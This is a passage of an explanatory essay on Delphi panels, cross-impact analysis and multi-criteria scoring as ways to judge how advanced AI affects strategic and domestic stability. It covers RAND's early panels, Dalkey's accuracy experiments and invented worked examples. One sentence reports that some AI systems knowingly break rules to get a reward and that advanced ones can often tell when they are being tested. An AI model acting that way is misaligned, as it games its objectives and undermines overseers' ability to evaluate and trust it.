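# Delphi panels, cross-impact analysis and multi-criteria scoring as ways to judge how advanced AI affects stability

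## What stability means and what a panel of experts can be asked about it

Governments preparing for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to judge whether a given course of development would make nuclear crises, arms races or their own political order more or less stable, but they have almost no data. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds that the use of AI in nuclear forces is at too early a stage to assess empirically and that there are logical arguments on both sides. Governments therefore have to rely on informed opinion. Expert elicitation means using structured procedures to obtain such opinion from specialists when data are missing.

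In a Delphi panel, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how one event or trend would change the chances of others. Multi-criteria scoring rates options on several criteria and combines the ratings. Analysts developed the earliest of these methods during the Cold War and have since applied such methods to reactor safety, sea-level rise and AI.

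Judgements about AI and stability influence policy thinking whether or not anyone writes them down. *Infinite Potential*, a paper from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants considered what would follow if China, rather than an American firm, were first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Some responses would have helped American AI development but might have undermined crisis stability. Participants could not look up what kind of advantage the first mover would gain, so how seriously they took those responses depended on what they believed it would be.

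### Crisis, arms race and domestic stability

Strategic stability began as a nuclear term, and its users have never agreed on one meaning. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, takes three senses from Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START arms talks. The narrowest combines crisis stability, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis, with arms race stability, the absence of incentives to enlarge or improve a state's nuclear forces. A broader sense is the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is peaceful and harmonious relations in general. New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* calls the narrowest sense the most common among nuclear specialists.

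The idea of crisis stability owes most to the strategist Thomas Schelling, who set it out at length in 1960. If one side's missiles can destroy the other's before launch, whoever fires first gains, and both sides know it. A government that does not want war may then strike because it expects to be struck. Schelling thought this fear could turn a crisis into war, not that it started crises.

Acton treats arms race instability as the same fear acting over a longer period. Within minutes or days, a frightened state can fire its weapons or raise their alert level. Within months it can move existing missiles, and over years it can build new ones. Early in 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the summer before, which seems to have been part of the reason he sent missiles to Cuba. Acton's definitions cover incentives that a state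 has *or perceives*, so an expert who rates stability is partly judging what leaders will believe, and knowledge of missiles or machine learning isn't enough for that.

The two parts can conflict. Submarines that an enemy cannot find give both sides less reason to fire first, and Acton credits such survivable forces with doing more than anything else for crisis stability in the Cold War. But they were also new nuclear weapons, and a rival could see the build-up as aggression. Experts asked only "were these submarines stabilising?" have to decide for themselves how to weigh the two parts, so two experts who agree on every fact may give opposite answers.

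Neither part covers domestic stability, which is the ability of a state's political and social order to absorb shocks without breakdown or seizure of power. Strategists mostly leave it out. The collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) generally discusses stability in terms of conflict between states, though a footnote allows that AGI could have profound effects on economies and institutions without causing a war. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence and sees the main danger in individuals and small groups who gain weapons of mass destruction or run campaigns of mass subversion. An expert who shares his view could rate an AI future as harmless for crisis stability and very bad for domestic stability.

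### What a single overall rating conceals

Recent work on military technology describes many developments that help one kind of stability and harm another, or both help and harm the same kind. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe how AI could combine with widespread sensors and precise conventional weapons to put mobile missiles at risk. That would weaken a state's second strike, its ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. They also describe a benefit of much the same technology. AI that sifts data during a crisis could help leaders tell signals from noise and find a way to de-escalate.

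Trinkunas and Lin discuss another conflict, which scholars call the stability-instability paradox. Nuclear weapons may deter all-out war so well that states feel free to fight smaller ones. A development could therefore deserve a high score for crisis stability and a low one for peace.

An effect may also change direction over time. Horowitz argues that users tend to trust a new technology too much at first, which leads to accidents, and may later trust it too little. Horowitz also expects states that are confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. A rating given without a date or country averages over these differences.

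Experts can give overall verdicts without a formal method. The contributors to the roundtable that Trinkunas and Lin introduce are, as a group, pessimistic about the short to medium term. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI analysis, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders. Essays and interviews bring out people's reasons well, but they are poor at showing how strongly each person holds a view or whether two people mean the same thing by "pessimistic". Structured questions are supposed to show both.

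### Probabilities, ratings and judgements of influence

A probability question needs an event and a date, such as "What is the chance that one nuclear-armed state attacks another's AI data centres before 2036?" The outcome will eventually be known. Over many such questions, an organiser can check an expert's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend Delphi panels for estimating the likelihood of key risks from AI, but warn that expert forecasting is especially hard for unprecedented events, which include most of those at issue here.

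Small changes in wording matter a lot. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose whether to race or pause. It uses a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction are often near 5 per cent, but the 15 per cent figure covers a wider event that includes permanent loss of human control. The model's results depend on which event the figure refers to.

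In a rating question, experts score how stabilising a development would be on a scale from −5 to +5. Ratings suit conditions that no single event would confirm. However, nobody can check whether −3 was correct, so organisers can compare experts with each other but not with the outcome. Experts may also use the scale differently. Averages don't account for the fact that −5 may mean nuclear war to one expert and a bad decade to another, or that an expert may consider the step from −1 to −2 much smaller than the step from −4 to −5.

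The remaining kind of question is about how one event affects the chance of another, such as how one state gaining a large lead in AI changes the chance of an attack on its data centres. In the form of cross-impact analysis that Koessler and Schuett describe, experts judge how likely each event is by itself and how likely it is given each of the others. They may answer in probabilities or on a scale such as −3 to 3.

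Probabilities have an advantage here, because they constrain one another. Take an invented expert who puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent overall and at 15 per cent if one state gains a large lead, and who thinks such a lead 20 per cent likely. The overall chance must equal the chance with a lead and the chance without one, each multiplied by how likely that case is:

0.05 = (0.20 × 0.15) + (0.80 × *x*)

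This gives *x* = 0.025. The expert's answers therefore imply that an attack is 2.5 per cent likely without a large lead, and the expert may want to reconsider them after seeing that figure. A score of +2 on a seven-point scale has no comparable implication. Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to ask for probabilities where they can.

A conditional probability does not establish a cause. Bitter rivalry might produce both the lead and the attack, so the two would occur together even if the lead provoked nobody. Koessler and Schuett say that cross-impact analysis finds correlations, so an analyst who wants to know whether preventing the lead would prevent the attack has to ask the panel that separately.

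### Three invented futures

Any rating made now starts from the AI of late 2026. The strongest systems work as agents, carrying out long chains of steps toward a given goal with little supervision, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that coding agents now play a crucial role in building AI. They also report that some systems knowingly break rules to get a reward, and that the most advanced can often tell when someone is testing them. A few writers hold that AGI already exists. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, does not yet exist, and much of the argument about stability concerns who would get it first and what the others would do.

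The following example, including its experts and numbers, is invented. It consists of three scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures rather than predictions.

- **Future A:** one developer or state is far ahead of the rest, amid open rivalry.
- **Future B:** several rivals are near parity.
- **Future C:** states have agreed on international limits to advanced AI and can verify that others keep them.

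There are real arguments for each. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a leading state could reassure its rivals that it would not trample them. It names two other ways to avoid preventive war (a war started to stop a rival from growing stronger): preserving a balance of capabilities and forgoing superintelligence. In Future A, nobody has offered such reassurance.

How bad that case would be depends largely on how suddenly a lead turns into power. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have gone to war before because they feared a rival's decisive advantage. They also give reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI, since the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons and politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects capabilities to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no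 single moment would offer anyone absolute dominance. Even then, the belief that a lead will be decisive could cause harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the danger of an all-out race comes from the *expectation* that the winner's advantage will be overwhelming and lasting.

Near parity removes some of that fear, and Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. But near parity still gives every rival a reason to keep racing. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two nearly equal rivals might each enter a war expecting to win.

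Future C looks the safest on paper, but a panel would not be unanimous about it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that verification would require intrusive monitoring of military and economic secrets. Their objection is mainly about whether Future C could come about. A rating assumes that it has, and that its limits work. The probability of reaching Future C is a separate question, and experts who mix the two will mark C down for being unlikely.

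Seven invented experts rate each future from −5 (strongly destabilising) to +5 (strongly stabilising), where 0 means no change from the end of 2026. Every row lists the experts' ratings in the same order.

| Future | Kind of stability | Ratings by experts 1 to 7 | Mean | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crisis | −4, −3, −5, −4, +1, −2, +3 | −2 | −3 | −4 to +1 |
| A | Arms race | −4, −3, −4, −5, −2, −3, 0 | −3 | −3 | −4 to −2 |
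| A | Domestic | −3, +1, −2, +2, −1, −4, 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 to +1 |
| B | Crisis | +2, +1, −1, +3, +2, −2, +2 | +1 | +2 | −1 to +2 |
| B | Arms race | −4, −3, −5, −4, −3, −5, −4 | −4 | −4 | −5 to −3 |
| B | Domestic | −2, −1, −3, 0, −2, −4, −2 | −2 | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| C | Crisis | +3, +2, +4, +1, −2, +3, +3 | +2 | +3 | +1 to +3 |
| C | Arms race | +4, −4, +4, +5, −4, +4, −2 | +1 | +4 | −4 to +4 |
| C | Domestic | +2, +1, +2, 0, −3, +3, +2 | +1 | +2 | 0 to +2 |

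The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted. In the first row, the seven ratings add up to −14, so the mean is −2. The median is the fourth rating in order, −3. Two experts who see some good in a dominant leader raise the mean without changing the median. The usual reason for preferring the median is that a few extreme answers have little effect on it.

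Spread is how much the experts disagree. The simplest measure is the range from the lowest answer to the highest. The table instead gives the middle half, which runs from the second to the sixth of the seven ordered answers and so leaves out the lowest and the highest.

The row for Future C and arms races shows why a summary should report the spread of scores. Four experts think that verified limits would calm the race and three think the opposite, perhaps because they expect states to spend heavily on whatever the limits don't cover. A reader could take the mean of +1 for mild approval, which nobody on the panel expressed, or the median of +4 for strong approval. The median is also fragile, because it would drop to −2 if one expert moved from +4 to −4. Real experts can disagree this sharply. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent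 race to AGI might improve stability by shortening a dangerous period of ambiguity, whereas Miles Brundage sees the speed itself as the danger. If two such views were scored +4 and −4, they would average 0, the same as the scores of two people who think that speed makes no difference.

All seven experts scored Future B between −5 and −3 for arms races, but experts can agree this closely and still all be wrong.

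Averaging the three means for each future gives −2.0 for A and about −1.7 for B. A minister who saw only those two figures would think the futures were nearly equal, although this panel expects B to make crises slightly safer and arms races worse than A would. Averaging also gives domestic order the same weight as avoiding nuclear first use, and expert 5 the same weight as expert 1. An organiser can instead set explicit weights for the criteria or the experts, but must then defend them.

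## RAND's first Delphi panels on bombing, automation and war

The seven invented experts rated each future only once, whereas a Delphi panel gives its experts feedback and asks them to answer again. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi procedure around 1950 for the US Air Force, which needed estimates of things that nobody could measure. They had already tried pooling the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, which anyone could check within a day, and they next turned to nuclear war.

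### Seven experts and the number of bombs

In 1951 the mathematician Olaf Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki type the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further rounds of questionnaires, the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360.

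The report stayed secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then published a shortened version, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, which described the method as a way to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". The experiment could measure consensus but not reliability, because nobody has ever learned the right number of bombs. Much of the method's appeal is probably that a planner can do far more with a range of 167 to 360 than with a range of 50 to 5,000.

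In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) later named three defining features of Delphi, each meant to correct a fault of committees. One of them, anonymity, stops forceful people from dominating the group. Dalkey noted that whoever talks most has a large influence on a discussion, although how much people talk has very little to do with what they know.

In controlled feedback over repeated rounds, the organisers decide what panellists hear of each other's views. They normally send back the median and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Sometimes they add the reasons panellists gave for unusual answers.

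The third feature is a statistical group answer, usually the median of the last round. Organisers do not seek unanimity, as Dalkey explained in *Delphi*, and final opinions normally differ.

### Six panels look fifty years ahead

Delphi became widely known after Gordon and Helmer used it to forecast up to fifty years ahead in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Of about 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, 42 of whom worked for or advised RAND. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people replied.

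The science panel began by proposing breakthroughs, which the organisers reduced to a list of 49. Each member then assigned each breakthrough probabilities across a series of future periods, from which Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which that member gave it a 50 percent chance of having happened. They judged that the panel agreed closely enough on ten breakthroughs. From the other 39 they picked 17 that seemed worth pursuing, reworded some, and asked members who had given unusual dates to explain them.

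One of those items was the widespread use of drugs to change personality. Its median date moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The item's wording and some of the panel's members also changed along the way, and Gordon and Helmer could only guess how much of the shift came from those changes and how much from panelists changing their minds.

The automation panel expected the automation of offices and services to displace a quarter of the then-current workforce, with a median date between 1974 and 1979. A third of its members expected social upheaval, while most thought countermeasures would prevent severe disruption. The panel then scored ten countermeasures for effectiveness, desirability and probability, an early case of multi-criteria scoring. Creating new types of job ranked at or near the top on all three criteria, and legal protection for household and service jobs ranked last on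 all three.

The three sets of scores were highly correlated. Perhaps governments are more likely to adopt policies that work. But people who like a policy may also rate it as effective and likely to be adopted, which psychologists call a halo effect. In that case, three criteria provide little more information than one. Panelists rating AI futures on crisis stability, arms race stability and domestic stability could similarly give a future they dislike low scores on all three.

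The war panel came closest to the subject of crisis stability. Its median estimate was a 10 per cent chance of another major war within ten years. For 25 years the report's summary gives 25 per cent and its commentary 20. Asked how such a war would start, members gave these relative chances:

| Way a major war might start | Chance, if war came |
|---|---|
| Escalation of a political crisis | 45% |
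| Escalation of a minor war already under way | 37% |
| Inadvertence | 11% |
| Surprise attack without an acute crisis | 7% |

One of the measures the panelists rated most desirable was for both sides to develop invulnerable weapons that respond after a delay and cannot make a surprise attack. That fits Schelling's account of crisis stability.

The panel estimated the chance of war twice, in June 1963 and January 1964, and its estimates fell. Among members who replied both times, nobody raised their ten-year estimate, and the median cut was a fifth. Gordon and Helmer thought that events in those seven months had made members more hopeful. When rounds are this far apart, a panel's answers may change as much because of the news as because of the exchange of views, and a panel on AI would be especially prone to this.

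Gordon and Helmer also asked how far the chance of war would fall if governments vigorously pursued each member's favoured measures. The panel's median estimate for ten years fell by 75 per cent, but the median of the members' individual reductions was only 25 per cent. Both figures can be right. For example, five hypothetical experts might put the chance of war at 1, 2, 10, 20 and 30 per cent. If the middle one cuts 10 to 2.5 and the others each cut their figure by a quarter, the panel's median falls by 75 per cent, although four of the five cut theirs by only 25 per cent. Someone who read only the group medians would greatly overestimate how much the experts thought these measures would reduce the chance of war.

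Members of the weapons panel proposed 58 systems, 32 of which made the final list. They estimated one set of dates assuming that policy would not change and another assuming that a government would start a crash programme. For more than half the systems, they expected a crash programme to cut the waiting time by at least half. When Gordon and Helmer asked for dates without either assumption, the estimates were a median of 30 per cent less precise than those for unchanged policy, because members had to forecast politics as well as engineering.

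The panels judged most items one at a time, which left the organisers to work out how they were connected. For example, the science panel expected efficient production of synthetic food within 40 years, while the automation panel thought an effective system for distributing goods worldwide might come only later in the twenty-first century. Gordon and Helmer had to combine the two forecasts themselves to see the danger that people would go hungry even though food was plentiful. Gordon later helped to devise cross-impact analysis to deal with such links.

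### How the forecasts turned out

Gordon and Helmer used the panels' medians to sketch the world in 1984 and 2000. They expected 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the actual figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. The sketch for 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon and "quite effective" ground-launched defences against intercontinental missiles, but neither existed by then. Nobody had landed on Mars by 2000, and fusion power was still experimental.

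The panels did better on contraception and organ transplants. They could also be too cautious. Newspapers delivered electronically to the home appear only in the sketch of what might be conceivable by 2100, but people were reading them on home computers in the 1990s.

The war forecast is harder to assess. No major war broke out in the following 25 years, but that was the likely outcome whether the true chance of war was 25, 10 or 1 per cent. Checking the panel's calibration would require many such forecasts.

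Answers converged when questions were repeated, and the middle half of the final answers was typically five-eighths as wide as it had been at first. For example, the automation panel forecast when a machine would "comprehend" standard IQ tests and score above 150. In one round the median date was 1995 and the middle half ran from 1985 to 2025. Gordon and Helmer then explained that "comprehend" meant being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the middle half shrank to 1984 to 2000. Machines that answer such questions at that level arrived only in the 2020s, a decade that the earlier range had reached into but the narrower one missed by twenty years.

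### Convergence in the running example

A new panel of five invented experts rates the crisis stability of Future A, in which one developer or state is far ahead amid open rivalry. The organiser tells them the median and spread of their ratings, and they rate it again. Each row lists the experts in the same order.

| Round | Ratings | Range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | −4, −3, −1, +2, +4 | 8 | −1 | −0.4 |
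| After feedback | −3, −2, −1, 0, +2 | 5 | −1 | −0.8 |

The range has shrunk from 8 points to 5, but the median hasn't moved. The narrower range alone doesn't show that the panel now knows more. Dalkey pointed out that the median cannot move unless somebody crosses it, and here the other four experts only moved towards the middle expert's estimate. The mean has fallen slightly because the two optimists lowered their estimates by a total of four points, while the two pessimists raised theirs by a total of two.

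If −4 was the right rating all along, the panel's answer was 3 points off both before and after the feedback. The feedback also led the only expert who had it right to change their rating, though nobody gave a reason for doing so.

The same change in ratings would be informative if a new fact had caused it. The expert at +4 might have assumed that the leader could not find its rival's submarines, then learned from another panellist that it could. A table of ratings doesn't show why they changed. To find out, an organiser has to ask the panellists.

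### Dalkey's tests on questions with known answers

In 1968, Dalkey and colleagues ran a series of experiments to test whether Delphi improves accuracy, using questions whose answers the researchers could look up. The panellists were students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, in groups of 11 to 30. They estimated figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 or the number of women marines at the end of the Second World War. After each round, they normally saw the group's median and quartiles.

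Even before any feedback, the median of a group's estimates is always at least as close to the truth as half the group. If the true answer lies above the median, everyone who guessed below the median is further from the truth, and the reverse holds if the true answer lies below. Dalkey needed to know whether feedback added anything to this advantage.

It improved accuracy a little. Over 220 questions, the median became more accurate on 89, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. When its accuracy changed, it improved 64 per cent of the time. Losses did not outnumber gains in any of the 11 groups, so the effect is probably real, at least for this sort of question.

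Answering a second time doesn't seem to explain the improvement by itself. One group answered again after 24 hours without feedback, and its median improved on nine questions and worsened on nine. Another group answered again after half an hour, also without feedback, and its median improved on four questions and worsened on seven. When this group received feedback, its median improved on nine and worsened on five.

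The comparison with ordinary discussion is less clear. In one experiment, Delphi groups of five gave the better answer on 13 questions and face-to-face groups did on 7, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another, 23 people went through a Delphi round, which improved the median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4. They then discussed the questions in small groups, which improved 9 and worsened 8. Dalkey also cited a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi was more accurate on 13 and the students' usual methods were more accurate on 2. Dalkey concluded that discussion probably makes group estimates worse more often than not, but wanted further experiments.

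#### Who changes their mind

Students were more likely to change an answer the further it was from the median. Distance from the true answer also mattered, but far less. Students who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate than those who changed it, and Dalkey used this to explain part of the improvement.

In a hypothetical example, the true answer is 10. Half the group answers 12 and the other half answers 24, so the mean is 18. If the people at 24 then move to 18 and the rest stay at 12, the mean falls to 15, which is closer to the true answer.

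The mean moves toward the truth in this example only because the people who stick to their answers are better informed. If the true answer were 30, the same move from 18 to 15 would take the mean further from it. Students who stick to a guess about telephones may well know something about the subject, but it is much less obvious that the experts who refuse to change their answer on whether an AI lead would provoke a war understand the matter best.

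Dalkey found that wider disagreement in the first round went with larger errors, so the initial spread was a useful warning. After feedback, the average error for a given spread was larger than before. Dalkey called this "too much convergence", because the answers had drawn together more than the gain in accuracy warranted. An organiser who reports only the final spread will therefore make a panel look more certain than is justified, and reporting the first-round spread as well would be safer.

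More rounds may not help either. Dalkey had already reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) that answers converge mainly between the first and second rounds. In one of the later experiments, accuracy peaked in the second round and then declined.

Gordon and Helmer had defended their study by saying that Delphi need not suppress an unusual opinion, because its holder can give reasons and persuade the others, though they admitted that they had not pressed hard enough for those reasons. When Dalkey tested feeding back reasons, accuracy did not improve. This may be because he used almanac questions, since a student guessing at the number of telephones in Africa has few good arguments to offer. No experiment in the series fed back hard information.

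Gordon and Helmer had also wanted panellists to rate their own competence on each question. Dalkey singled out those who rated themselves highly and found that they never did better than the whole group. The group's average self-rating was more useful, because errors were smaller on questions where it was higher. So self-ratings may help an organiser spot weak answers, even if they don't help in choosing experts.

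### Sackman's attack

In *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) judged the method by the standards of social experiments and psychological tests and concluded that conventional Delphi is unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He wanted rigorous questionnaires to replace it, except as an informal way to stimulate ideas. In *Delphi Critique* he complained that the answers of experts and laypeople are mostly indistinguishable, that organisers present raw opinion as systematic prediction, and that they do nothing to control halo effects.

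Much of this criticism applies to the 1964 study. Half its respondents came from RAND or advised it, some volunteers answered questionnaires meant for other panels, and the scores for automation policies were suspiciously correlated. Sackman had good grounds for saying that Delphi fell short of the standards for a scientific test. But he acknowledged that he had not systematically compared it with its competitors, so he had much weaker grounds for saying that another way of consulting experts would do better.

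The best defence of Delphi rests on that gap. Gordon and Helmer had argued ten years earlier that planners will rely on intuition about the distant future anyway, and that most objections to Delphi apply even more to less systematic ways of using intuition. Dalkey's results partly support them, since feedback helped more often than it hurt. But the results don't show that feedback helps much, or that it helps experts forecast unprecedented events.

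*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, offers a different defence. It concedes that long-range forecasts are often inaccurate and that some disenchantment followed the studies of the 1960s, but argues that a forecast can still be useful if it helps people tell genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind. That seems a fair test, but Delphi can fail it. Some of the disagreement over Future A is genuine, and some is avoidable because experts have misread the question or missed a fact. Feedback that draws everyone towards the median reduces both kinds without distinguishing them.

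Later advice has focused more on how to run panels well than on whether to run them. Rowe and Wright (2001) recommend five to 20 experts and take the average of the final-round answers as the group's judgement. In Dalkey's data, the error was still falling with groups of 29, though the members were interchangeable students rather than hard-to-find specialists.

Sackman's criticism did not stop the method from spreading. By 1969, Dalkey had already put the number of studies finished, under way or planned at well over a hundred, mostly in industry. Military use is harder to trace. In *The Use of the Delphi Method Within the Defense Department* (1974), Eisbernd, an Air Force major, found little sign of it in the department, but he used only unclassified sources. The CIA had applied the method to a question close to strategic stability in *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military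 Objectives* (1971). Researchers have since used it to question large panels about the risks of AI.

### When there may be no correct answer

Dalkey's experiments dealt only with facts, but a stability rating is partly a value judgement. An expert who scores Future C has to decide how much a calmer arms race is worth if states also start spending on whatever the limits don't cover. Dalkey thought it might still make sense to treat such judgements as estimates of a "correct" answer if they passed three tests: the answers should not be spread evenly or pile up at both ends of the scale, they should converge after feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar results. He had some evidence that answers converge very little when people are only saying how they feel.

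The invented ratings of Future C for arms races, which split the seven experts four to three, would fail the first test. Telling the panel that the median is +4 would pressure three of them to give up a view that nobody had refuted.

Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 for questions like this. It keeps the anonymous rounds but is meant to bring out opposing positions instead of consensus. In *The art in policy Delphi practice*, Vicente Oliva (2026) reviewed 164 policy Delphi studies and found no generally accepted way to design or analyse them, so the results depend a good deal on the organisers' choices. On Future C, the organisers would report two camps and then use the next round to ask each what evidence about military spending would change its mind.

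## Cross-impact analysis, from the Minuteman missile to climate scenarios

A Delphi panel that forecasts events one at a time can give answers that cannot all be right. For example, a panel might give a 60 per cent chance that a verified treaty limits advanced AI in 2036, and a 60 per cent chance that one country is far ahead of the rest that year. If the panel also thinks that no country could be far ahead under such a treaty, the two forecasts are inconsistent, because the chances of two events that cannot happen together cannot add up to more than 100 per cent.

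Medians can create the same problem even when every expert is consistent. Suppose three experts each divide 100 per cent between Futures A, B and C. One gives them 60, 30 and 10 per cent, another 10, 60 and 30, and the third 30, 10 and 60. The median for each future is 30 per cent, so the medians add up to 90 per cent.

Computer Sciences Corporation's *Study Plan to Identify Long Term National Telecommunications Needs and Priorities* (1974), a handbook for NASA, points out that Delphi treats forecasts as independent, which they may not be. It recommends cross-impact analysis for events that make each other more or less likely. Experts judge the direct influences between events, and a calculation gives the indirect ones. Panula-Ontto (2016), in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, considers the indirect influences the interesting part, because together they may cancel or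 reverse an influence that looked important by itself.

### From a card game to a computer program

Gordon and Helmer invented cross-impact analysis in 1966, two years after publishing their long-range forecasts. They first used it in a game called *Future*, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotion. As Gordon explains in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), each card showed an event with its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events. Players could also invest in an event they wanted, but sometimes the best way to get it was to invest in a different event that made it more likely.

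In 1968 Gordon and his colleague Hayward turned the game into a computer program. Their procedure went as follows:

1. The analysts list the events, using published work, interviews and their own ideas.
2. They estimate the probability that each event will happen by a chosen date.
3. For every pair of events, they judge whether the first would make the second more or less likely, and how strongly. They do the same in the opposite direction. These judgements fill a table, the cross-impact matrix.
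4. The computer picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. An event with a probability of 0.2 happens if the number is below 0.2.
5. If the event happens, the computer updates the probabilities of the others. If it doesn't, they stay the same.
6. The computer repeats steps 4 and 5 until it has decided every event. This completes one run and produces one scenario.
7. After 1,000 runs, the share of runs in which an event happened becomes its revised probability.

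The order was not entirely random, since events that had to come before others went first. Gordon and Hayward used a quadratic formula for the updates, which can be written like this:

*P′* = *P* + *k* × *S* × ((*t* − *m*) ÷ *t*) × *P* × (1 − *P*)

*P* is the probability of the affected event before the update, and *P′* is its probability afterwards. *k* is +1 if the first event promotes the second and −1 if it hinders it. *S* is the strength of the influence, from 0 to 1. The forecast covers the next *t* years, and the first event happens after *m* of them, so an early event has more effect than a late one and an event in the final moment has none. The last two terms keep the result between 0 and 1.

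Suppose the chance of an attack on a rival's AI data centres within ten years is 5 per cent, and that one country gains a large lead after four years. If the lead makes an attack more likely, with a strength of 0.8, the probability of an attack rises to 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7.3 per cent.

Selwyn Enzer, who later revised the method, objected that this formula does not let one event greatly change the chance of a very unlikely one. Even an immediate lead with the maximum strength of 1 would raise the chance of an attack only from 5 to 9.75 per cent. The invented expert who earlier put that chance at 15 per cent if one country gains a large lead could not have entered this estimate. This limit is a serious fault in a tool for studying wars and catastrophes, most of which are unlikely in any given decade. Gordon and Hayward had chosen the formula partly for convenience and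 encouraged others to try alternatives.

### The Minuteman test

Gordon and Hayward tried the program on two subjects, making all the estimates themselves. One was the American decision to deploy the Minuteman, an intercontinental missile that entered service in 1962. The other was the future of transport, where fast underground trains gained more from the cross-impacts than any other mode. They also raised the starting probabilities of some events to simulate government investment in them, and compared the results with those of the original run.

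The Minuteman test is weak evidence of how well the method forecasts. By 1968 the United States had deployed the missile, and Gordon and Hayward knew this when they chose the events and judged their influences. A fair test would use judgements made before the decision, or by people who didn't know how it turned out. Gordon and Hayward could rank events by their final probabilities to get a plausible story, but they recognised that other stories were equally consistent with the matrix.

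An analyst named Johnson later found that average probabilities settled after about 50 runs. But an event with a 5 per cent chance would happen only two or three times in 50 runs, so studying rare disasters requires many more.

### Limits on conditional judgements

Leaving the other probabilities alone when an event fails to happen is correct only if the starting probabilities have a particular meaning. The expert's 5 per cent might be the chance of an attack *assuming no large lead*, in which case it should stay at 5 if no lead appears. But experts usually have the whole future in mind, and the 5 per cent may already allow for a possible lead. The chance of an attack should then fall to 2.5 per cent without one, as the earlier calculation showed. If the computer leaves it at 5, and a lead is 20 per cent likely and raises it to 15, the average becomes:

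(0.20 × 0.15) + (0.80 × 0.05) = 0.07

The expert said 5 per cent and, whenever the computer decides the lead first, gets back 7, although nobody has learned anything new.

When starting probabilities allow for the other events, they also limit what experts can say about pairs. Gordon gives the example of two events with chances of 50 and 60 per cent. In 100 imagined futures, one happens in 50 and the other in 60, so they must happen together in at least 10 and can do so in at most 50. Given the more likely event, the chance of the other must therefore lie between 10/60 and 50/60, or 17 and 83 per cent. For any events *A* and *B*:

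(*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − 1) ÷ *P*(*B*) ≤ *P*(*A* given *B*) ≤ *P*(*A*) ÷ *P*(*B*)

A negative lower limit counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. An expert who thinks an attack 5 per cent likely and a lead 20 per cent likely can put the chance of an attack given a lead at no more than 25 per cent. An answer of 30 per cent would contradict the other two estimates, and the expert would have to change one of the three. Gordon thinks one of the main benefits of the exercise is what experts learn from such corrections.

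Answers can stay within these limits and still clash. The chance that both events happen has to be the same whichever one the calculation starts from:

*P*(*A* given *B*) × *P*(*B*) = *P*(*B* given *A*) × *P*(*A*)

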